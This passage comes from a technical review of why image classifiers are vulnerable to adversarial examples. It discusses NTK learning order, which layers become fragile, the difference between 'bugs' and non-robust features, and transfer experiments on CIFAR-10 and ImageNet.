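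The pixels of CIFAR-10 images don't come close to meeting these assumptions. In the theorem on individual images, m can be at most 1,024 for d = 3,072, even if all the images are exactly orthogonal, and real images are not. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which implies that the typical inner product of two CIFAR-10 images is at least 9% of their squared length (after subtracting the average image). That is five times the figure for random points in the same space, and with inner products this large the theorem would cover at most three images.

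The cluster version allows larger training sets but needs very tight clusters. With ten exactly orthogonal centres in 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' condition holds only if images typically differ from their centre by less than 2% of the centre's length. Photographs of different dogs differ far more than that. The condition also implies that a linear classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly, which no linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pixels does. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The simulations suggest that the same bias occurs well outside them, although no theorem here guarantees that it occurs on CIFAR-10.

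Clusters are more plausible in the last layer of a trained network, where images of one class tend to gather around a common average. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, likewise look for approximate clusters in the internal representations of pretrained networks rather than in pixels. But if each of the ten classes forms a single cluster in the last layer, the network has nothing to average there. Averaging would have to happen in earlier layers, among patterns that the labels don't distinguish. Large distances between clusters in the last layer don't guarantee robustness either, because earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the last layer's input.

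## When and in which layers non-robust features appear

If a network's earlier layers combine patterns in a fragile way, researchers should be able to find out which layers do this and when during training. For lazy training, an exact theory describes the order in which a network learns its features, and on CIFAR-10 the robust ones tend to come first. Ordinary networks change their features as they train, and there are conflicting measurements of when fragility appears in them.

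### How a fixed kernel orders learning

In lazy training, the NTK stays fixed. Its values for all pairs of the n training images form an n-by-n similarity matrix K. An eigenvector of K is a list of n numbers, one per image, that K multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. For example, one eigenvector might have positive entries for images with bright backgrounds and negative entries for images with dark ones.

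Let r be the list of the network's remaining errors on the training images. With squared error and small steps, each step of gradient descent changes r by −ηKr. Along an eigenvector, the change is −ηλ times the error, so each part of the error shrinks independently of the others. After t steps, the fraction left is

exp(−ηλt).

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01. For an eigenvalue of 10, exp(−5), or 0.7%, of the error remains after 50 steps. For an eigenvalue of 0.01, 99.5% remains after 50 steps, and reaching 0.7% takes 50,000 steps.

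A linear classifier shows why large eigenvalues might be associated with robustness. Its kernel is x·x′, and its eigenvectors correspond to the principal directions of the images. The eigenvalue of a direction is n·s², where n is the number of training images and s is their standard deviation along that direction. By Goh's formula, a Euclidean attack of size ε lowers the direction's usefulness by ε/s. Gradient descent learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first, and these are the least fragile because they have the largest s.

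For the first 216 principal directions of CIFAR-10, s is typically about 0.93, so an attack of size 0.5 lowers usefulness by about 0.54. For the other 2,856 directions, s is about 0.06, and the same attack lowers usefulness by about 8.5. Usefulness can't exceed 1, so a typical direction among these can't be robustly useful. Deeper networks have more complicated kernels, and whether the same order holds for them has to be measured.

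### Robust features near the top of the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the prediction of a fully trained lazy network into one feature per eigenvector:

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (k(x)·vᵢ) · (vᵢ·y).

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training images, vᵢ is the eigenvector and y lists the training labels. The network's prediction is the sum of the features.

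They scored each feature as a small classifier. Its usefulness is its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness is its accuracy after a one-step attack of size 8/255 on that feature alone. With two equally common classes, a feature is useful if its accuracy exceeds 50%, and it is also non-robust if the attack reduces its accuracy to about zero. Ilyas and colleagues measured correlation with the label instead, so the two sets of scores are not interchangeable.

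Tsilivis and Kempe examined the first 100 features of each kernel, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and airplanes. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. The fourth seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other features were useful but non-robust, and these looked random to people. A lazy network therefore learns mostly robust features first and adds non-robust ones later, which would explain why robustness falls as training continues.

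The features were similar across seven kernels, five for fully connected networks of different depths and two for convolutional networks. The top five features looked alike, and the usefulness and robustness scores had similar distributions. However, these networks are all simple, and the comparison does not include a ResNet.

Kernels rebuilt from only the most robust features gained some robustness on automobiles and airplanes, but on the ten MNIST digits they could not reach good accuracy without losing robustness. As with feature averaging, features that are individually robust may still form a fragile classifier when combined.

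### Fragile features before the first step

One can calculate this kernel from the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and the training images, without training a network. The labels affect each feature only through the number vᵢ·y, which sets its sign and strength. In lazy training, gradient descent therefore determines how much of each non-robust feature the network has learned by a given step, but does not create the features.

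The random draw of initial weights hardly matters in a very wide network, because the randomness averages out and every draw gives nearly the same kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this with two-layer networks of 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. They computed perturbations from the kernel, without access to the trained weights. These perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks' own gradients, eventually to 0%. Networks from different random seeds also had very similar gradients, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

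These measurements do not rule out a contribution from leftover starting weights. The researchers subtracted each network's initial output, the untrained function f₀, before measuring, because their kernel formula leaves it out. In lazy training, sensitivity in off-data directions would survive in f₀, so the subtraction would remove it.

Other work also finds fragility in this regime. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that wide lazy networks remain vulnerable to a single-step gradient attack even when they generalise well. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that gradient descent in the lazy regime produces vulnerable networks when they fit noisy labels without losing accuracy on unaltered inputs.

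### The kernel of a network that learns features

Ordinary networks leave the lazy regime, so their kernel changes during training. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked this change in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using 500 training images. They measured the distance between two kernels as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their matrices.

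During standard training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and came close to its final form within 30 epochs. During adversarial training, it also settled quickly, but into a different form. Switching from standard to adversarial training at epoch 50 changed the kernel only a little compared with its early changes. Earlier studies had mainly examined the early stages of adversarial training, and *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) cautions that the kernel can also change later.

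Loo and colleagues froze a kernel and trained a linear model on its features to find out what the kernel contributes by itself. They discarded the original network's output, so any robustness had to come from the frozen features or the new training. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD attacks of 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Standard training on top | Adversarial training on top |
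|---|---|---|
| From random starting weights | 34.11% / 0.00% | 10.46% / 6.27% |
| After standard training | 85.06% / 41.41% | 84.85% / 76.15% |
| After adversarial training | 79.65% / 55.46% | 81.23% / 57.50% |

For comparison, ordinary adversarial training gave 81.58% and 51.77%.

The starting kernel supports neither good accuracy nor robustness, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem that lazy training can't purify features. After standard training, the network has essentially no robustness, yet a new linear model on the features of its trained kernel classifies 41% of attacked images correctly. Loo and colleagues suggest that a standard network does most of its fitting in the early epochs, while its kernel is still fragile, and that little error is left to correct by the time the kernel becomes more robust.

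These figures need checking with other attacks. The researchers warn that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and may not find the weaknesses of linear models on frozen kernels. The 41.41% figure varied by almost ten percentage points between runs. The 76.15% figure is well above the result of ordinary adversarial training, and without a test such as AutoAttack, it could partly reflect uninformative gradients.

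In another experiment, they trained a network adversarially for ten epochs, then continued training on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack was 62.09% with the kernel frozen, but 44.99% with ordinary gradient descent at a low learning rate, which moved the kernel by a distance of only 0.014. Small changes to features during standard training can apparently greatly reduce robustness, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

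Tsilivis and Kempe also compared standard and adversarial training in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated further at first but stopped changing sooner, and it stayed far smaller than under standard training. More of its weight was also in its top 20 eigenvalues, as expected if those belong to robust features. Loo and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training spread the kernel's weight over more directions. The two studies used different networks and measures, so their results may not conflict, but a more concentrated kernel can't yet be treated as a reliable sign of robustness.

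### How far the kernel findings carry over

The claim that adversarial examples can be calculated before training does not hold for ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues found that attacks made from the starting kernel did not transfer at all to a fully trained ResNet-18, but attacks made from networks at later epochs did. The success rate rose steeply for attacks made over the first 15 epochs of standard training and then slowly declined for later ones, so the final network's weaknesses resemble those of the network at a fairly early stage. A ResNet-18 acquires its non-robust features during training, and the first few epochs seem to matter most.

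For a fixed kernel, the exponential formula applies, and the network learns the top features first. If the kernel changes during training, a feature near the bottom can move up the ranking before the network has fitted the labels. In the experiments with frozen kernels, kernels taken from early in training gave little robustness and later ones gave more. "Robust features first" therefore describes the order of learning within one kernel, not over the whole training of an ordinary network.

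In the theory of *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, a standard network learns the dense, fragile patterns first. Despite the apparent conflict, this order is compatible with the kernel theory, because both theories depend on the total strength of a pattern. In the paper's simulation, a strong pattern of size 2 appears in one patch and a weak pattern of size 1 appears in fifteen. If a linear filter reads all the patches and adds up its responses, the kernel's eigenvalue for each pattern grows with the square of its summed strength, which gives 2² = 4 for the strong pattern and 15² = 225 for the weak one. The kernel formula therefore also predicts that the network learns the weak pattern first.

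Large eigenvalues do not imply robustness here, because the attacker can overwrite every copy of the weak pattern at once. Whether CIFAR-10 classifiers learn robust or non-robust features first depends on whether the dataset's strongest overall signals are large in each place or weak but widespread. Tsilivis and Kempe found robust signals among the largest eigenvalues for automobiles and airplanes, but they tested only those two classes and simple kernels. Telling all ten classes apart, including cats from dogs, may require weaker signals from the start.

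The theories also differ on later training. In lazy training, a network learns each feature at its own rate regardless of the others, but in a network that learns features, the pattern it learns faster early on can slow its learning of the other.

### Robustness measured over training

Direct measurements of when fragility appears are inconclusive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw accuracy under attack fall late in standard training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report a late rise instead, in a ResNet-18 trained without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and attacked with PGD throughout training. Its accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and came close to its accuracy on unaltered images after 200,000.

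They attribute the rise to changes in the network's linear regions. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of pixel space and bends where those regions meet. Late in training, the bends moved away from the training images and gathered near the class boundary, which left the network smoother around each image. The effect did not occur with batch normalisation, which most CIFAR-10 networks use.

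Extreme confidence after such long training may have made PGD less effective, as with some networks trained on robust datasets. The late rise is therefore weak evidence of real robustness unless it also appears under an attack that does not need gradients.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a network's internal responses to clean photographs and to photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur. In the first layers, the two sets of responses were most alike early in training and then grew less similar. Freezing those layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2% to 42.5%. This supports the idea that standard training gradually makes early layers more fragile. However, corruptions are not chosen to fool the network, so sensitivity to small adversarial changes may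 develop differently.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 reached its best accuracy under attack at epoch 108 of 200 and then got worse on test images. The paper hypothesises that the network first learns features shared by several classes, then replaces them with features specific to one class and memorises training images. Loo and colleagues similarly found that features learned through adversarial training are shared by more classes than those learned through standard training.

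### Retraining part of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the vulnerable layers by retraining parts of a network separately. They divided two ResNet and two VGG networks (another convolutional design) into six modules each, gave some modules new random weights, and retrained only those, with the rest frozen. They used adversarial training for the chosen modules if the original network had standard training, and standard training if it had been trained adversarially. They then attacked the resulting networks with 200 steps of PGD.

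On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early modules had learned from attacked images. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of a standard network did not make it robust. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network with standard training removed its robustness but had little effect on its accuracy on unaltered images. In a layer-by-layer test of ResNet-18, the gains from adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers, and no single layer was responsible for them.

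The critical layers came later in networks trained on larger photographs. The middle modules also mattered on ImageNet and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of it. Siddiqui and Breuel attribute this partly to the larger objects, which a network can recognise only by combining information from a wider area.

They conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. The evidence that it is necessary is good, but it partly reflects the order in which the network processes an image. A perturbation reaches the early layers first, and if it overwrites the class information there, later layers can't restore it. The early layers could therefore be the best place to stop an attack even if later layers add fragility too.

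The claim that robust early layers are sufficient is harder to accept, because Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 lost its robustness after standard training of its later layers alone. The results may differ partly because the experiments retrained different layers. Early layers that are retrained adversarially are trained on attacks against the whole network, so they can compensate for weaknesses in the frozen layers above them. Later layers trained on unaltered images aren't trained against attacks and can develop new weaknesses.

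Siddiqui and Breuel also replaced the weights of single layers in a trained ResNet-50 with random ones. In early layers, this tended to increase robustness, although it often reduced accuracy on unaltered images. If leftover starting weights were the main problem in these layers, fresh random weights should be at least as harmful as the trained ones. The result suggests that training is the main problem instead, but a random layer may also weaken the signal an attacker relies on.

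In the same networks, adversarial examples produced internal responses that ordinary images rarely produce. The two sets of responses were visibly different after the first blocks of layers and almost completely separate after the last. A perturbation could therefore be exploiting off-data directions or pushing a useful feature far beyond its normal range, but it isn't simply replacing a dog's usual features with a frog's. After adversarial training, the responses to adversarial and ordinary images largely overlapped.

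### Standard training before adversarial training

If standard training filled a network with features useless for robustness, it would prepare the network poorly for adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ignition Phase* by replacing the first part of a 100-epoch adversarial schedule with standard training. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) had already delayed adversarial training in a similar way to save time.

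Wang and colleagues varied the length of standard training before switching to adversarial training. After 20 epochs of standard training, the networks gained most of their robustness within about five epochs of adversarial training. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, networks trained this way reached 36.21% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 and 72.97% on unaltered images, compared with 36.23% and 70.16% for adversarial training throughout.

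| Epochs of standard training, out of 100 | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

Replacing 10 to 30 adversarial epochs with standard ones saved between 8% and 25% of the training time, because an adversarial epoch took about six times as long. The gains in robustness were too small to count as an improvement. A longer standard phase also left fewer epochs for adversarial training, at a lower learning rate, so the decline in robustness after 40 epochs doesn't show that fragile features had become hard to remove.

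The fast recovery suggests that adversarial training can reuse much of what a standard network has learned, as Allen-Zhu and Li's purification account predicts. The kernel also moved little when Loo and colleagues switched to adversarial training, which supports the same conclusion. But in their other experiment, a kernel distance of only 0.014 accompanied a difference of 17 percentage points, so a small movement does not establish that the network kept its features and removed only their fragile parts.

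## Experiments that try to separate data from training

An adversarial example that exploits a pattern in the CIFAR-10 images should also fool networks trained on those images from other random starting weights, while one that exploits what remains of a network's starting weights should fool only that network. Researchers have trained networks from different random starts and measured how well adversarial examples transfer between them. The networks share many weaknesses, but each also has some that the others lack, and either kind is enough to fool a standard network at the usual limits on perturbation size.

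### Shared and private sensitivity

Two linear classifiers show what transfer measures. Suppose their weight vectors are s + r₁ and s + r₂. The part s is common to both, while r₁ and r₂ are private parts at right angles to s and to each other. Let s have length S and each private part length R. The strongest perturbation of length ε against the first classifier points along s + r₁ and moves its score by

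ε · √(S² + R²).

The same perturbation moves the second classifier's score by

ε · S² / √(S² + R²),

which is S²/(S² + R²) times as far. If S and R are equal, the second score moves half as far as the first. That may or may not change the prediction, depending on ε and on how confident the second classifier was. So a transfer rate of 50% at some limit doesn't mean that half of a network's sensitivity is shared.

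A shared weakness also doesn't have to come from the data alone, because all the networks were trained with gradient descent. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures would belong to s, since their direction doesn't depend on the random start. The harmful direction that Vardi and colleagues derived from the sum of the labelled training images would also belong to s. It changed networks' predictions even when the labels were random.

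A weakness that only one network has does not necessarily come from its starting weights, because two networks can learn different useful patterns from the same photographs. A new random seed also normally changes the order of the training batches, so it changes the gradient updates as well as the starting weights.

### Transfer between seeds and between architectures

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often adversarial examples transfer between CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks with different random initialisations. He attacked one network with ten PGD steps towards a chosen target class, then showed the perturbed images to a newly trained network. He counted a transfer only if the new network predicted the same target class. This happened for 52.1% of the images at the per-pixel limit of 8/255 and for 82.5% at a Euclidean limit of 2.5, five times the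 usual limit.

Purely private perturbations would almost never transfer in this sense. If a network gets 5% of ordinary images wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it predicts any particular wrong class for about 0.6% of them. Random starting weights therefore can't account for a rate of 52.1%. But the other 47.9% may not have been purely private, because they could have contained shared patterns too weak to change the new network's prediction.

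Ilyas and colleagues compared how well adversarial examples transfer to different architectures with how much each architecture can learn from the perturbations. They trained five architectures on the relabelled dataset with deterministic targets, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures in the standard way and tried to fool them with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. The trend was similar when an attack counted as successful only if the model predicted the target class. The paper plots the transfer rates without listing the values, and five points can establish only a rough trend.

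This comparison is better evidence for non-robust features than transfer alone, but the trend could still have another cause. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 may process images similarly, which would make it better at learning from the ResNet-50's perturbations and easier to fool with them. Similar architectures may also respond similarly to gradient descent, so the trend can't show whether the data or the training led them to rely on these patterns.

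### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

To isolate the private part, Nakkiran added a correction to the attack. He trained ten more ResNet-18 networks from fresh random starts. Each attack step then moves the image so that the target network f favours the chosen class t while the ten other networks keep predicting the correct class y:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ − α · ( ∇ₓL(f, xᵏ, t) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xᵏ, y) ) ).

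In the linear example, an attack that lowers a positive score moves the image along −(s + r₁). The correction moves it along the average weight vector of the ten other classifiers, which is close to s because their private parts largely cancel. If both terms have equal weight, they sum to roughly −r₁, leaving only the target network's private part.

Nakkiran then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with deterministic targets. The table's last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the perturbed images. Accuracy on the correct labels again reflects the perturbations, and accuracy on the shifted labels reflects the visible content.

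| Attack | Success on the target network | Transfer to a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, per-pixel, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Corrected, per-pixel, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Corrected, Euclidean, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The corrected attack hardly ever transfers, even to networks outside the group of ten, but it fools the target network on nearly every image at the standard per-pixel limit. Private sensitivity alone could therefore bring a network's accuracy under attack close to zero.

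The learning test is less clear than the transfer test. The correction makes the other networks more likely to assign each image to its original class, so it reinforces features that predict the shifted label. A new network might learn those features and miss a weak but useful pattern in the perturbation.

Random targets avoid this problem because the assigned label doesn't depend on the original class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with both kinds of target. With random targets, accuracy on ordinary test images was 62.0% for PGD perturbations but only 11.3% for corrected ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With deterministic targets, the figures were 33.4% and 7.8%. The corrected perturbations therefore appear to contain almost nothing that helps classify new photographs, which makes them adversarial bugs.

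It's still unclear how the target network acquired its private sensitivity. It could come from starting weights that training left in place, or from updates that depend on batch order or on chance details of the training images. Separating these explanations would require training networks from the same starting weights with the batches in different orders.

### A dataset with only robust features

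Nakkiran also built a dataset that contains no fragile pattern that predicts the class, but standard training on it still produces a fragile network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and started as either all white (pixel value +1) or all black (−1). He then added a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel value and gave 10% of the images the wrong label.

A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values can tell white from black even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. But for a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 per value flipped the prediction on almost every test image.

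The wrong labels cause the problem. About 1,000 training images look like one class but have the label of the other, and only their random pixel noise distinguishes them from correctly labelled images. To fit them, the network must respond strongly to that noise. In 3,072 dimensions, the Euclidean distance between a white and a black image is about 111, but between two white images with different noise it is only about 4.5. A network that assigns opposite labels to those two white images must change its score about 25 times as steeply as one that only separates white from black.

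Nakkiran found that the network was robust if he stopped training after one epoch, and that it became fragile only with both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. The one-epoch result counts against random initialisation as the main cause here, because the network had the same kind of random start whether it trained for one epoch or twenty, and the later updates made it fragile.

But the data also contribute to the lack of robustness, because without the wrong labels the same procedure gives a robust network. How far this applies to CIFAR-10 depends on how many of its training images have wrong or ambiguous labels, or are so unusual that a network can fit them only by memorising details.

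Engstrom and colleagues accepted both demonstrations in their reply. They agreed with Nakkiran that some adversarial examples are bugs and others exploit useful features, and noted that their original claim required only that some exploit useful features.

They also took the failed learning test as support for their explanation of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that don't transfer. The new result also fell on the trend line they had found for the five architectures. They pointed out that standard networks stay robust on the squares dataset when there is no label noise or overfitting, and argued that this experiment therefore also illustrates the influence of the data.

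The reply is weaker where Engstrom and colleagues argued that PGD perturbations contain more than a slight trace of non-robust features. Their evidence was that networks trained on the deterministic dataset follow the perturbations more than the visible content. This was true in their own experiment (43.7% against 16.2%), but in Nakkiran's per-pixel version the new network followed the visible content more often (40.4% against 23.7%). The preference for non-robust features therefore depends on details of the attack and the training.

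### Sorting adversarial examples by their effect on other networks

Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist but not how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues developed a score to estimate this. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random seeds, and averaged the predicted probabilities of the four. They then compared these averages for the original image x and the perturbed image x′:

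JSΔ = JS( f̄(x), f̄(x′) ) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. The denominator ρ is the average distance between two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the target class. A score near 1 means the other four networks classify the perturbed image as a different class. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely changes their outputs, so Crawford and colleagues treat the perturbation as a bug.

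The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD attacks. Each cell shows accuracy under attack, followed by the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10, the loosest of three thresholds.

| Per-pixel limit | Standard training | Robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% / 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% / 39.6% | 42.2% / 40.3% | 83.2% / – |
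| 5/255 | 0.7% / 14.5% | 9.3% / 30.9% | 78.8% / 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% / 0.2% | 2.0% / 9.6% | 61.6% / 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% / – | 1.7% / – | 14.2% / 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% / 3.5% |

In the standard network, most successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs, but hardly any are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than non-robust features do, and that gradient-based attacks use the features once the perturbation limit is large enough.

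The fall to 0.2% occurs because ordinary PGD at 8/255 uses the rest of its perturbation budget on directions that also affect other networks. If a bug can flip an image at 3/255, the same bug can still flip it at 8/255, and Nakkiran's corrected attack found private perturbations for 98.6% of images at that larger limit.

The threshold is also strict. If the four networks are certain of the original class, a perturbation that moves 2% of the probability to the target class already scores 0.10 under the usual definition of the distance, but their average prediction switches to the target class only at a score of about 0.56. Many perturbations that don't count as bugs would therefore fail to fool the other networks, so a 0.2% share of bugs is compatible with Nakkiran's transfer rate of only 52.1%.

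To check the distinction further, Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from training to finished adversarial examples at 16/255. Of the examples from ordinary PGD, 95.1% kept their target label. Only 3.9% of those from Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the original class. Bugs thus depend on a precise arrangement of pixels. The random changes wouldn't be a reliable defence, because a better-informed attacker could take them into account, which this attack didn't do.

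### Changing the training method

Crawford and colleagues also kept the CIFAR-10 images the same and changed the training method. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly:

minimise over w: E[ max over small changes e of L(w + e, x, y) ].

At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy under attack was 79.1% with SAM and 66.5% with standard training, and the share of bugs fell from 64.3% with standard training to 27.8% with SAM. At 5/255, accuracy was 0.7% for both networks.

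One attack tested whether SAM had also made the shared features more robust. It followed the gradients of the four other networks but stopped only when the target network was fooled. This excludes most private directions. The table gives the average size of the smallest successful perturbation.

| Training | Euclidean size | Largest change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.013 (3.3/255) |
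| SAM | 0.38 | 0.013 (3.3/255) |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 0.051 (13/255) |

SAM removed many bugs without making the shared features harder to change. This supports treating bugs and shared features as different weaknesses, and contradicts an earlier suggestion that SAM encourages a network to learn more robust features. With standard training, shared directions alone can on average fool the network well within the usual limits of 0.5 and 8/255, so a network without bugs would still fail on most images.

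SAM and adversarial training both start from random weights and use gradients, but they lead to different kinds of sensitivity. Neither the data nor the random starting weights therefore fix the number of bugs. SAM might have reduced what remained of the starting weights or prevented later updates from creating bugs, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Standard training on the robust dataset gives much less robustness than adversarial training does, and the score helps with the open question of why. At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on a network trained this way were bugs, which is evidence against the explanation that the dataset teaches robust features but offers no protection against bugs. Crawford and colleagues then used this network to build a new dataset by the same reconstruction method, and the images looked more like those from a standard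 network than those from an adversarially trained one.

They conclude that the network had gone back to non-robust features. In their view, a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, so a dataset can't force standard training to use the robust combination. This makes the training procedure partly responsible for the remaining fragility, although the filter may also have let fragile patterns through.

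The method's main weakness is its assumption that whatever affects the four other networks is a feature of the data. Gradient descent could have given all five networks the same fragile combination, and the score would still count it as a data feature. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range, and warn that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

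### Entangled robust and non-robust features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) explored an earlier version of the idea that robust features contain fragile ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, they asked whether non-robust features are separate quirks of a dataset or small parts of patterns that people also recognise. For example, the texture of a dog's nose might be a fragile clue that belongs to the robust pattern of a whole dog. They call such fragile features entangled.

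They combined the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues in one test. They trained a ResNet-50 on a relabelled dataset, which should teach it non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network. These images should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should not exceed the 10% expected from guessing. Each column heading gives the Euclidean limit on the perturbations used to train the network from which the images were rebuilt, and 0 means a standard network.

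| Training of the tested network | Original test images | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Relabelled, deterministic targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The results with random targets are weak evidence about entanglement, because robust feature leakage could explain them. With deterministic targets, which rule out this explanation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only one to four percentage points better than guessing. The gap was larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracy was 22–24% and guessing gives 11%.

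Springer and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, because the robust features reduce accuracy. But the conclusion depends on the rebuilt images containing no separate non-robust features. Networks trained on such images have limited robustness, which suggests that the images may still contain some. If they do, a network could score above chance without any entanglement.

The top row of the table shows more directly what networks share. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 58.3% of images rebuilt from another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one. Repeating the test with other starting weights gave the same pattern. So a considerable part of what one standard network responds to has little effect on another, even when both have the same design and training data.

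The transfer of attacks between networks improved in a similar way. Springer and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, using perturbations of length up to 2, and tested the perturbed images on standard networks with other architectures. Attacks towards a target class mostly failed when the source was a standard network, but worked far better when the source had been adversarially trained with perturbations of length up to about 1/16, an eighth of the usual limit. For attacks without a target class, the advantage over a standard source disappeared with more adversarial training.

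They explain this by saying that robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones. The linear example suggests another mechanism. If slight adversarial training shrinks the private part R and leaves s alone, a perturbation of the same length moves the second classifier's score further, up to a maximum of ε · S. With R three times as large as S, removing the private part would roughly triple the effect. This can happen without the source network's features becoming more universal, because less of the perturbation lies along directions that affect only that network.

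This reading also fits the high success rate of Nakkiran's corrected attack, since both results imply that much of a standard network's vulnerability is specific to that network. The poor transfer from standard sources seems to conflict with his transfer rate of 82.5%, but he used the same architecture for both networks and a slightly larger perturbation limit. Networks with the same architecture may share weaknesses that other architectures lack, so architecture may partly determine which fragile patterns a network learns.

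### Non-robust features that mislead on unaltered images

Attacks artificially change an image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassifies because of non-robust features. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Their detailed results are all for ImageNet, not CIFAR-10.

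| Correct on the unaltered image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the adversarially trained network | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

They call the 2,140 images the jammed set. Across 17 adversarially trained networks of several designs, its share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

To test whether fine detail had misled the standard network, Zhang and colleagues blurred the images by removing high frequencies. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, compared with none before. A stronger blur reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only the standard network had got right. The researchers also transplanted the fine detail of jammed images onto photographs that both networks classified correctly. The standard network gave the resulting image the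 same wrong label as the jammed image in only 0.17% of cases. They infer that the fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its own image.

Small changes affected which images were jammed more than how many. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the jammed set and added 873 others.

A useful feature only has to be right on average, so misleading images don't require a new kind of feature. In the earlier example with two measurements, the faint one points to the wrong class in 5% of images and the broad one in 10%. If these errors are independent, only the broad measurement is right in 4.5% of images, and only the faint one in 9.5%. These figures are close to the ImageNet ones by coincidence, but the example shows that a jammed set of a few per cent is unsurprising.

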